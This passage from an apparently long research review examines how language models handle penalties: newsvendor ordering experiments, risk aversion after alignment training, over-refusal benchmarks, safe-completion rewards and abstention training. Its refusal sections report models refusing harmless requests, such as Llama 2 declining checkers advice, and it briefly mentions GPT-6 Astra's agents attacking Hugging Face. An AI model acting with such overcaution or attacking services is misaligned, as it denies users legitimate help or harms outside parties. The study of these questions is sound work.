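Liu and colleagues write that GPT-4o performed near-optimally, but its orders in the table are not close to optimal. They also tested normally distributed demand and lognormal demand, which has a long tail of high values. In a separate experiment, they gave the models the formula for the best order and raised the range of demand to between 901 and 1,200. The next table gives the share of the required shift that each model made.

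| Demand | Formula supplied | Best orders | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | No | 75 and 225 | 5% | 5% | −7% |
| Normal | No | 117 and 184 | 8% | 17% | 1% |
| Lognormal | No | 135 and 165 | 15% | 89% | −6% |
| Uniform, 901–1,200 | Yes | 975 and 1,125 | 88% | 100% | 1% |
| Normal, 901–1,200 | Yes | 1,017 and 1,084 | 66% | 100% | −11% |

Without the formula, GPT-4o came close to the best orders only under lognormal demand, and that result may be partly luck. It moved its order by 7 of the required 150 units under uniform demand, 12 of 67 under normal demand and 27 of 30 under lognormal demand. A model applying the quantile rule would have moved its order furthest under uniform demand.

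Under lognormal demand, GPT-4 barely responded to the costs, ordering 168 units in the high-margin condition and 164 in the low-margin condition. Its high-margin order was only 3 units from the optimum because the optimum happened to be near its usual answer. Testing that condition alone could make it look as if GPT-4 had adjusted for the costs.

With the formula, GPT-4o's average orders were within about one unit of the optimum. GPT-4 made most of the shift, and LLaMA-8B still made none. The percentages that Liu and colleagues report make LLaMA-8B look better than it was. Its low-margin order under uniform demand was only 2.6% too high because the orders were so large, but it ordered almost the same amount in both conditions (1,002 and 1,001 units).

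Liu and colleagues also supplied the formula under the original demand of 1 to 300, but there they report only how the errors changed over the rounds. GPT-4o's errors hardly changed, which they take to mean it applied the formula at once. But a model that made the same large mistake in every round would also show no change. Under normal demand without the formula, for example, GPT-4o's low-margin error was just as steady, even though its orders were 41 units too high.

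### Profit and cost framings

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, gave five models the newsvendor problem for 20 rounds under two descriptions of the same payoffs. The goal was either to maximise expected profit or to minimise the shortfall from the profit the model could have made by knowing demand in advance. The two goals have the same solution, but people often take more risks when a choice is about losses, which in this problem means ordering more.

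The researchers measured how strongly each model stuck to average demand, μ, by writing its order as

order = μ + (1 − α)(best order − μ).

An anchoring factor α of 0 means the model ordered the best quantity, and a factor of 1 means it ordered average demand. In the high-margin condition, GPT-4o hardly moved from average demand, with factors of 1 and 0.925 in the two framings. GPT-4.1 made about 60% of the adjustment (α = 0.405), and DeepSeek-V3 adjusted in the wrong direction (α = 1.375). Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring.

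Changing the framing made little difference. Qwen 2.5's factor, for instance, was 0.70 with the profit description and 0.74 with the cost description. Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the models became more willing to take risks when the prompt described costs. Prompting for slow, deliberate thinking helped much more, lowering Qwen's factors to 0.255 and 0.245.

These factors all come from one cost ratio. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite may have worked out the best order quantity, or it may tend to order a lot whatever the costs are. Only a low-margin condition could distinguish these explanations.

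### Newer models and longer stocking problems

No preprint seems to have tested a reasoning model released in 2026 on the one-period newsvendor problem, with or without tools for running code. None seems to have tested whether language models shift a forecast towards the less costly error, either. The closest newer evidence comes from multi-period stocking problems, where leftover stock carries over and deliveries may arrive late.

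Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, tested Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini on 1,320 such problems, some based on sales data from the clothing company H&M. The profit on a sale was 1, 4 or 19 times the cost of holding a leftover unit for one period. The researchers compared the models with a standard ordering formula. They also tested a combined method, in which each model estimated demand and the formula placed the order. They measured the tendency to overstock by the share of periods that ended with stock left over, which should rise as missed sales become more expensive.

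| Who places the order | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 19 | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 47.0% | 52.7% | 59.7% | 12.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.6% | 75.2% | 76.4% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.7% | 79.6% | 82.5% | 7.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 54.4% | 54.6% | 58.1% | 3.7 |
| Formula, using Gemini's estimates | 58.6% | 64.3% | 69.1% | 10.5 |

All three models moved in the right direction, but less than the formula did. Gemini's increase was about a fifth of the formula's, and Grok's was about three fifths. The formula is only a rough standard, since late and lost deliveries prevent any method from matching the ideal share exactly. Using Gemini's demand estimates in the formula restored most of the response, so its weak response when ordering directly came mainly from how it turned those estimates into an order.

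Gemini's overstocking reduced its profit most where leftovers were relatively expensive. With stable demand and immediate delivery, Baek and colleagues found that Gemini and the formula both earned 97% of the ideal profit at a ratio of 19. At a ratio of 1, Gemini earned 62% and the formula 78%. Across all the problems, Gemini earned more than the formula despite responding weakly to costs, because it detected lost deliveries and changes in demand.

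*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) tested the newer models Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5. Each model managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, in which a missed sale cost $20 and holding a unit cost $1 a week. The models had to detect hidden problems, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, and wrote down their reasons each week. The researchers scored total cost on a scale where 0 matches a simple rule that ignores all warning signs and 1 matches a Bayesian program that uses the same data. The program also had the probabilities of each problem starting and ending, which the models did not have.

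Each of the four models named 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week. Their scores were 0.62 for GPT-5.4, 0.49 for Claude, −0.13 for Grok and −0.23 for DeepSeek, so two of them would have done better by following the simple rule. Recognising a danger was not enough for the models to choose a response of the right size. Some responses were too weak. In one run, Claude correctly identified port congestion but stopped ordering by sea, then ran out of stock for four weeks. Others were too strong. DeepSeek, for example, responded to a two-week canal closure with air freight, a four-week price lock and far more stock than it needed. The costs never changed, so the experiment can't show whether these models would order less if missed sales cost less.

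### Anchoring, risk aversion and failure to compute

A model might order too little in the high-margin condition because it dislikes risk. Economists describe risk aversion with a utility function, which gives the value of each amount of money to the decision-maker. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, use the function

u(x) = −exp(−αx),

where a larger α means stronger risk aversion. With α = 0.01 per dollar, a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38, although its expected gain is $50.

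Applied to the newsvendor problem, with demand spread evenly between 0 and 300, the function gives these best orders.

| α per franc | Low-margin order | High-margin order | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximises expected profit) | 75 | 225 | 150 |
| 0.001 | 57 | 153 | 96 |
| 0.01 | 21 | 38 | 17 |

Risk aversion lowers orders in both conditions, because every extra unit adds to what the seller could lose if demand is low. It can make the shift between conditions very small, as it was for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But it can't explain why those models ordered more than twice the best amount in the low-margin condition.

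Liu and colleagues designed their experiment with demand of 901 to 1,200 to rule out risk aversion. Even the worst case, ordering 1,200 units at the higher cost when demand is 901, makes a profit of 12 francs. But each leftover unit still loses what it cost, and a larger order still makes profit more variable. Adding 900 guaranteed sales raises every possible profit by the same amount, so an agent with the utility function above would order exactly 900 more units. The experiment therefore removes overall losses but not risk. It also supplied the formula, so it can't show the effect of removing losses alone.

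Anchoring on average demand fits the pattern better, because it would make orders too low when the margin is high and too high when the margin is low, as Liu and colleagues found under uniform and normal demand. The models may also anchor on the latest demand. After its largest errors, GPT-4o moved its order towards the last demand figure in 83% to 100% of cases under uniform demand, compared with 17% to 38% for people. But Zhao and colleagues found that models follow recent demand less than people do, so this tendency may depend on the prompt or the model.

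Anchoring alone would still put the low-margin order between 75 and 150, but all three models ordered more than 150. They seem to have had a separate tendency to place large orders, and their written reasons suggest how it might arise. In both conditions, those reasons emphasized the risk of the cheaper error, which was lost sales when the margin was low and excess stock when it was high.

The three models failed in different ways. LLaMA-8B could not use the formula even when it was in the prompt, and in one case used 0.25 as the target probability instead of 0.75. GPT-4o could use it almost perfectly, so its earlier errors came from not applying a suitable rule, not from an inability to do the arithmetic. GPT-4 sometimes calculated the right answer and then changed it. In one reply, it used the formula to get 225 units but said it would order 210 to reduce the risk of a surplus. Liu and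 colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the models' architectures, but the models also differ in size and training, and the experiment does not separate these causes.

Handing the calculation to other software avoids some of these errors. *Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) tested a system in which a language model interprets an inventory problem and a separate solver finds the policy. It reports that this system had significantly lower costs over 70 scenarios than a model doing everything itself. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o's answer included a store's 80-unit capacity but recommended restocking to 80 whenever stock fell to 89. A solver would prevent such mistakes, but it still needs the right costs as input.

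### Whether alignment training makes models risk-averse

None of these inventory studies compares a model before and after preference training, so they can't show whether that training weakens or strengthens the response to costs. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) compared risk preferences before and after alignment training. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B, an open model with little earlier alignment training, on data about harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, separately and together. They then asked each copy whether it was risk-averse, and how much of $10 it would put into an investment with an even chance of doubling or losing the money.

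The original model mostly described itself as risk-neutral. The copy trained on all three kinds of data described itself as risk-averse in 98% of its replies and invested less, especially when the stakes were higher. Telling it to be risk-loving did not easily reverse the change. The effect also appeared when the models used transcripts of earnings calls to predict whether investment would rise. The average prediction fell from 0.124 for the original model to 0.050 after harmlessness training and 0.001 after training on all three kinds of data.

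This is evidence about risk aversion, not hedging. A bet with an even chance of doubling or vanishing has the same expected value as keeping the money, so an agent that maximises expected gain has no reason to prefer any amount, and investing less is not a response to a larger penalty. The investment predictions are harder to interpret because Ouyang and colleagues say the fully trained model no longer made meaningful forecasts. A score near zero might mean caution or a lost ability to do the task. The fine-tuning also involved only one small model, so larger assistants trained with RLHF may behave differently.

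Dhoot and colleagues made models risk-averse on purpose, with the idea that people could more easily pay a risk-averse AI to cooperate than one willing to gamble on seizing more. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to behave as if that description were always in the prompt. The training situations were open-ended and contained no menus of bets with stated probabilities. In the tests, one question offered a model with $70,000 these options:

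- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing $70,000
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing $70,000.

The two options have expected gains of about $14,000 and $679,000. Dhoot and colleagues count the option with the smaller expected gain as correct because, with α = 0.01 per dollar, the other option's higher chance of losing everything outweighs any possible gain. An agent that hedges to maximise expected gain would choose the option with the larger one.

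The training worked much better on the two Gemma models than on the two Qwen models, at least on questions in this format. But on bets close to the point where the agent should be indifferent, the larger Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious every time. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which was not intended.

Developers can also build risk aversion into the reward used for RLHF. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes RA-RLHF, which replaces the average reward with a measure that concentrates on the worst outcomes. Suppose one response earns 10 points in nine cases out of ten and loses 5 in the tenth, while another always earns 2. The first has the higher average, 8.5, but a policy trained on the worst tenth of outcomes would choose the second. It would make the same choice even if the loss were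 only 1 point.

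## Refusals and default answers learned from penalties

A model that ignores a penalty stated in a prompt may still avoid what its developers penalised during training. Refusals are the main example. Developers train assistants to refuse requests for dangerous help, and this training can also make them refuse harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal.

We should expect some over-refusal from a model that maximizes expected gain. Suppose the model gains 1 for answering a harmless request, −H for answering a harmful one, and 0 for refusing. If the request is harmful with probability p, then by the earlier rule for answering or abstaining, the model should answer only when p < 1/(1 + H). With H = 99, it should refuse any request that has more than a 1% chance of being harmful. It should therefore refuse every request with a 2% chance, even though 98 in 100 of them would be harmless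 on average.

The number of needless refusals therefore can't show whether a model is hedging. A hedging model refuses more often as harm becomes more likely or more serious, whereas a model that has only learned to avoid certain words or topics refuses whenever they appear, even if there is almost no risk.

### Safe questions with alarming words

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). They also wrote 200 unsafe questions by making small changes to the safe ones, such as replacing the process with a person. They read the models' responses and separated full refusals from partial ones, which mix refusal with help. Some models had a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the conversation.

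| Model | Safe, full refusal | Safe, partial refusal | Unsafe, full refusal | Unsafe, partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |

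Many of Llama 2's refusals are hard to explain as hedging. With its original system prompt, it answered a question about where to buy a can of Coke by warning about illegal drugs. Without that prompt, it explained how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft but refused to help someone beat their partner at checkers. The chance of harm is close to zero in all three cases, so answering has the higher expected value unless the possible harm is implausibly large.

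Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to particular words instead of the meaning of the whole question. If "killing" appeared mostly in dangerous requests during Llama 2's safety training, the model could have learned to refuse whenever it saw the word. They could not check this because Meta has not published the training data.

They also argue that developers may reasonably accept some over-refusal. A model that won't explain how to stage a massacre for a TV show is less useful to screenwriters, but it also blocks people who disguise a dangerous request as fiction. If the model can't tell these users apart, refusing both may be its best hedge. A model that distinguishes them better can refuse fewer safe requests. GPT-4 fully refused the same share of unsafe questions as Llama 2 run without a system prompt, but fewer than half as many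 safe ones.

The two system prompts also had very different effects. The safety prompt made Mistral fully refuse 128 more unsafe questions and 22 more safe ones. Llama 2's prompt made it fully refuse only four more unsafe questions, all of which it had already partly refused, and 60 more safe ones. An agent with access to its own refusal rates would have much less reason to add the prompt if it were Llama 2 than if it were Mistral.

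### The trade-off across models

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested over-refusal on a larger scale. The researchers had an open model write toxic prompts and rewrite them as safe ones, then kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that at least three leading models had refused. They gave the hard subset and 600 toxic prompts to 32 models. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

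Hedging and crude avoidance could both produce this correlation. If a model estimates the risk of each request and becomes more cautious, it will refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The same happens if a model adds words to the list it avoids. The correlation shows that most models had limited ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, but not what they based their decisions on.

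Refusal rates on the hard subset varied widely between releases. Llama 2 70B refused 96.0% of the prompts, Llama 3 70B 37.7% and Llama 3.1 70B only 3.0%. Claude's rate fell from 91.0% for Claude 3 Opus to 43.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Gemini's rose from 9.7% for version 1.0 Pro to 88.0% for 1.5 Pro. The last GPT-3.5 Turbo release refused 12.7%, down from 57.4% for the first, but it also refused only 62% of the toxic prompts. Rates on the hard subset are much higher than users would normally see, because the researchers chose prompts that models had already refused. Choosing prompts this way may also have left the subset with an unusually large share of harmful prompts that the filter missed.

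The training mix and the system prompt can both shift a model's balance between refusing toxic prompts and answering safe ones. Cui and colleagues cite a finding by Federico Bianchi and colleagues that adding safety examples to fine-tuning data made models safer but could also make them reject safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones. Cui and colleagues also found that a system prompt asking for helpful and safe answers made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse about 35% more toxic prompts and 55% more safe ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20% and 10%.

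In developers' own tests, models now rarely refuse ordinary harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports refusal rates of 0.05% for Claude Opus 4 and 0.08% for Opus 4.1, a difference well within the margin of error. Opus 4.1 also gave harmless responses to a larger share of harmful requests (98.76%, up from 97.27%), so safety improved without a detectable increase in needless refusals.

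The rate has not fallen steadily since then. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on a later system card, reports 0.23% for Opus 4.5, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. The refusals occurred mainly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Harm is unusually serious in these areas, so a model that hedges would refuse needlessly more often there, but so would a model that avoids alarming topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes its over-refusal rate as among the lowest of any recent model. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fulfils more safe requests and refuses more unsafe ones than its predecessor, which also suggests better judgement rather than just a different level of caution.

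### Whether refusals follow the risk

*RefusalBench* (2026) is a more direct test. It sorted prompts about biological research by risk into benign, borderline and dual-use tiers, where dual-use prompts could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Refusal rates ranged from 0.6% for three models, including DeepSeek V3.2, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the benign prompts, which the researchers wrote as legitimate research requests.

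The gap between models doesn't rule out hedging, because developers may disagree about how much harm the answers could do. But that disagreement can't easily explain why GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of benign prompts and only 51.9% of borderline ones. The higher refusal rate for benign prompts came from four areas of biology that involve design. Unless the researchers put many prompts in the wrong tier, GPT-5.5 was reacting to something other than the risk.

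Whether a model refuses can also depend more on a request's wording than on the information requested. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. One was a dry engineering question, and o3 answered it fully. The other began by asking how to light the material at a distance, and o3 refused. The difference in wording is very weak evidence of the user's intent, and the answer would be equally dangerous in either case. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate a problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

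The evidence suggests that older models refuse requests based on surface features. Newer models seem to separate safe and unsafe requests better, so they must use more than a list of words. Their refusals therefore follow the probability of harm more closely, at least on ordinary requests. None of these studies varies the severity of harm while holding its probability fixed, so there is little evidence that models adjust their refusals to severity.

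### Safe completions

A model that can only comply or refuse has no way to give the safe part of an answer. OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 to change this. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tune the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage, they score the response and not the decision to comply or refuse. The reward is

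r = h × s,

where h measures helpfulness and s measures safety, both from 0 to 1. A response that fully follows the safety policy has s = 1, a minor violation has an intermediate score, and a severe one has s = 0. A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives.

This reward can make a partial answer the best choice. Suppose a response's helpfulness equals its level of detail, d, and its safety score is 1 − kd², where k is larger for more dangerous topics. The reward is then d − kd³, which is highest at

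d = 1/√(3k).

The best level of detail is 0.58 for k = 1 and 0.29 for k = 4, so the model should give half as much detail when the topic is four times as dangerous by this measure. Giving less detail on more dangerous topics is the closest equivalent in a chatbot to aiming away from the penalty circle.

The reward also can't fall below zero, so it doesn't reflect how much harm a severe violation would do. Suppose a full answer has a helpfulness of 1 and a 40% chance of being a severe violation, while a general answer is certainly safe and has a helpfulness of 0.5. The expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.5, so to maximize its reward, the model should give the full answer unless the chance of a violation exceeds 50%. A developer who wants more caution on the most dangerous topics has to write a stricter safety policy for them, so that more detailed answers count as violations.

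Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. In the experimental pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among responses judged safe, helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than a point on a four-point scale. Part of this increase comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score and a refusal with safety advice a higher one.

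Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's safety policy reached similar conclusions. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, in random order and without knowing which model wrote each one.

| Comparison | Rated safe, refusal training | Rated safe, safe completions | Refusal-trained response more helpful | Safe-completion response more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental models | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
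| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining failures were also less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a model grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the pointing task, this would be like touching the penalty circle less often and closer to its edge. But the researchers did not vary the severity of the possible harm while keeping the request otherwise the same, so their results don't show how closely the level of detail in a response follows that severity.

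Other methods improve refusals without changing when the model refuses. The one in *ALTSTEER* (2026) adds explanations and constructive alternatives. More useful refusals also lower the best threshold for answering. If a refusal is worth v instead of 0, the model should answer only when p < (1 − v)/(1 + H). With H = 99 and v = 0.5, the threshold falls from 1% to 0.5%, so the model should refuse more often, but the user loses less from each needless refusal.

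### What networks do with unfamiliar inputs

Training can also create a cautious default for inputs unlike those the model has seen. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unusual inputs, such as noisy images. The networks' outputs tended to move towards the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises average training loss if the network ignores its input. For a standard classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data.

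The researchers found that signals from unusual inputs shrink from layer to layer because those inputs match the learned weights poorly. The output then depends mostly on constants stored in the network, which are often close to the optimal constant solution. The pattern has exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool a network.

This default can produce caution if the training loss includes the right payoffs. In one experiment, a network classified images into ten categories, earning 1 for a correct answer, losing 4 for a wrong one and earning 0 for abstaining. The researchers trained it to predict the reward of each action, then chose the action with the highest predicted reward. A guess that ignores the image has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the default is to abstain. The network abstained more as the images became noisier. A standard classifier almost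 never abstained, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data.

On three other datasets, the reward-predicting network also did about as well as the classifier on familiar images and increasingly better as images became less familiar. But its default answer depends little on the size of the penalty. With ten equally common categories, abstaining beats a blind guess whenever the penalty for an error exceeds 0.11, so penalties of 0.2 and 400 would lead to the same default.

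### How language models learn to guess or abstain

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found a similar pattern in Llama 2 7B. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by testing how well the pretrained model could answer it. They hypothesized that the fine-tuned model would respond to new unfamiliar questions the way it had learned to respond to unfamiliar questions in training.

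In one test, researchers fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions. When the correct answers to unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over A to D, the model's answers to unfamiliar test questions approached the same even spread. When half were B and half were C, its answers shifted towards B and C. In another test, the researchers trained a model to say "I don't know" only on unfamiliar trivia questions, and it gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. A model trained on the same number of "I don't know" replies, assigned to questions at random, gave that reply about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

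The researchers then used reinforcement learning with two sets of payoffs. Both gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, but abstaining lost 3 points in the first set and earned 0 in the second. A blind guess among four options has an expected reward of 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75. This is better than −3 and worse than 0, so a model that doesn't know the answer should guess under the first set and abstain under the second. As the questions became less familiar, models trained with the first set turned to guessing, while those trained with the second turned to abstaining.

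Reward models have defaults too. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar training answers were correct, the model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, and when they were all wrong, it gave low scores. A reward model can therefore overrate claims it can't check, and policy training will then encourage the policy to make such claims.

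To prevent this, the researchers trained a reward model on answers written by the pretrained model it was built from. That model tends to make mistakes on unfamiliar topics, so most of the answers on those topics in the training data had low scores. A single reward model trained this way gives some of the protection of a pessimistic ensemble. The researchers compared it with a standard reward model trained on answers from GPT-3.5, using each to train a policy that wrote biographies and plot summaries. The table shows the average share of facts that were true.

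| Training method | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example texts | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

Compared with the standard reward model, the cautious one mainly reduced the number of false facts and left the number of true facts about the same. These experiments used one small model fine-tuned for narrow tasks, so the effect may be weaker in a general assistant trained on many kinds of data.

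### When the costs change after training

A model that learns a default this way does not recalculate it when the payoffs change. With 2 points for a right answer, a loss of 3 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, the model should answer when it is more than 60% sure. If the loss for a wrong answer later rises to 30 points, the threshold should rise to 94%. A purely learned policy would keep answering when the model is between 60% and 94% sure. Neither of Kang's papers tested such a change, but their models never received the payoffs as input, so they could not have detected one.

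This could explain why models in some studies abstained at nearly the same rate when the stated penalty rose. Learned caution may also be specific to one kind of risk. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, which reliably refuses harmful requests, gave confident answers surprisingly often when it was unsure. Safety training may have taught it to refuse harmful requests without teaching it to say when it is unsure.

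Developers can change a learned hedge by training the model again. *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, one of several safeguards it strengthened after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Developers can also add safeguards around a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, so its behaviour on those tasks doesn't show how the model itself weighs the risks.

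GPT-6 Astra can also change its refusals without further training. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company trained the model so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Maximizing expected gain would favor this change, because flagged users are more likely to misuse the answers. But OpenAI trained this response to the flag specifically, so it doesn't show that Astra would adjust similarly to a risk its training did not cover.

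## Training models with explicit penalties for error

If a fixed reward teaches a fixed level of caution, a developer can set that level by choosing the penalty for errors. Mohamadi and colleagues found that 11 models hardly responded to penalties stated in a prompt. They tested whether penalties work in training by training separate copies of a model with different penalties, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation.

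### How Reinforced Hesitation works

The method follows the RLVR procedure but changes the reward. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ. At each step, the training program takes a batch of problems and adds an instruction that allows the model to abstain. The model writes eight responses to each problem, and a checker scores each final answer. The program then makes responses more likely if they scored above the average for their problem and less likely if they scored below it.

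Because the program compares responses to the same problem, the model can learn to abstain on some problems and answer others. Suppose λ is 1 and the eight responses are six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.75, so abstaining scores above average and becomes more likely. With six right answers and two abstentions, the average is 0.75, so abstaining becomes less likely. *TruthRL* (2025) uses the same three-way reward with λ fixed at 1, and reports that abstention rose during training on some questions and fell on others.

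A penalty of 1 sets the confidence threshold at 0.5, which is too low for many uses. Abha Jha and colleagues (2026) also kept the penalty at 1, but varied the reward for abstaining, a, from −0.95 to 0.3. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that this is the same decision problem as varying the penalty, λ, with λ = (1 + a)/(1 − a). The range of a therefore corresponds to penalties between 0.03 and 1.86, while Reinforced Hesitation covers penalties up to 20.

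### Logic puzzles and a collapse into abstention

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, every character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver uses their statements to work out which. Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 of these puzzles with error penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. About a third of the puzzles were hard.

With no penalty, the model answered almost everything and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. The researchers report that with penalties of 1 to 5, errors fell below 2%, while the models abstained on 5–10% of easy puzzles and 60–95% of hard ones. These rates are uncertain because a caption in the paper's appendix describes near-zero abstention at the same penalties, and other figures imply an error rate of about 3% at a penalty of 1.

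The model trained at a penalty of 20 abstained on everything. The researchers also scored each model under every penalty. At a penalty of 20, universal abstention earns 0 points per puzzle, while the model trained at a penalty of 10 earns 0.559. More than 99% of that model's answers were right, above the 95% confidence threshold for a penalty of 20. Both models had the same starting network and training data, so a much better policy was available at a penalty of 20 and training did not reach it.

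The failure probably began early in training. Before training, the model ran past the length limit on about 90% of hard puzzles and 25% of easy ones. At a penalty of 20, each wrong answer lost 20 points and each of these unfinished responses lost 30, so abstaining was the quickest way to stop losing points. Once all eight responses to a puzzle are abstentions, they get the same score and the model learns nothing more from that puzzle. *KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" in factual question answering, where a model stops answering before it has produced enough right answers to learn from.

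The model trained at a penalty of 10 nearly collapsed in the same way. Around step 80 it abstained on 97% of easy puzzles, but by step 300 it abstained on only 10%. Training at a penalty of 10 and then raising it to 20 would be a simple test of whether early losses caused the collapse.

Even without a collapse, high penalties reduce the number of right answers. The model trained with a penalty of 10 abstained in 72% of its attempts at one puzzle that the model trained without a penalty solved every time. Asking again can recover some of the lost answers. When the researchers gave the model trained with a penalty of 1 up to 64 attempts, stopping once it gave an answer, its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and its share of wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%.

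A model can also abstain less than its reward favours, so the payoffs alone don't determine how cautious it becomes after training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 1 for openly expressing uncertainty and 0 for an error. A model could therefore earn the maximum reward by always abstaining. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a factual test, and 27.5% in GPQA. The paper attributes this to training changing the model's behaviour no more than necessary.

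### Fewer errors on maths problems

Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table averages 16 responses to each of 2,538 problems left out of training. They also used these problems to choose which saved version of each model to report, so the results may slightly overstate the models' performance.

| Training penalty | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right among answers given |
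|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 11.44% | 0.08% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.61% | 6.25% | 6.13% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.78% | 6.05% | 8.16% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.81% | 5.23% | 12.96% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.85% | 2.75% | 34.39% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the errors and lowered the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. Later reductions in errors came with larger losses of right answers. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 lowered the error rate by another 2.5 percentage points and the share of right answers by 19. This still benefits a user who loses 10 points per error, because per 100 problems the user gains about 25 points from fewer errors and loses 19 from fewer right answers.

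In the cross-evaluation, the model trained at the penalty being tested scored highest at penalties of 0, 1 and 10. At 2 and 5, a model trained at a neighbouring penalty scored higher by 0.01 or less. These comparisons show that the models suit different penalties, but a model could score highest and still skip questions it should have answered.

The researchers ran another experiment that allows a stricter test. They gave each problem to the model trained at the highest penalty and, whenever a model abstained, passed the problem to the model with the next lower penalty. We can calculate how often the next model was right on the problems the previous one skipped. If those problems were worth skipping, the next model's accuracy on them should be below the previous model's confidence threshold.

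| Model that abstained | Its threshold | Next model | Next model's answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 10 | 91% | Penalty 5 | 88% |
| Penalty 5 | 83% | Penalty 2 | 83% |
| Penalty 2 | 67% | Penalty 1 | 75% |
| Penalty 1 | 50% | No penalty | 32% |

The models trained at penalties of 1, 5 and 10 skipped problems that were, on average, not worth answering. The model trained at a penalty of 2 was slightly too cautious, but the extra answers in that row cover only about 2.5% of cases. The models' behavior is close to the best policy. However, averages can hide individual problems that a model should have answered, and the next model's accuracy is only a substitute for the first one's.

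### When abstaining on almost everything is right

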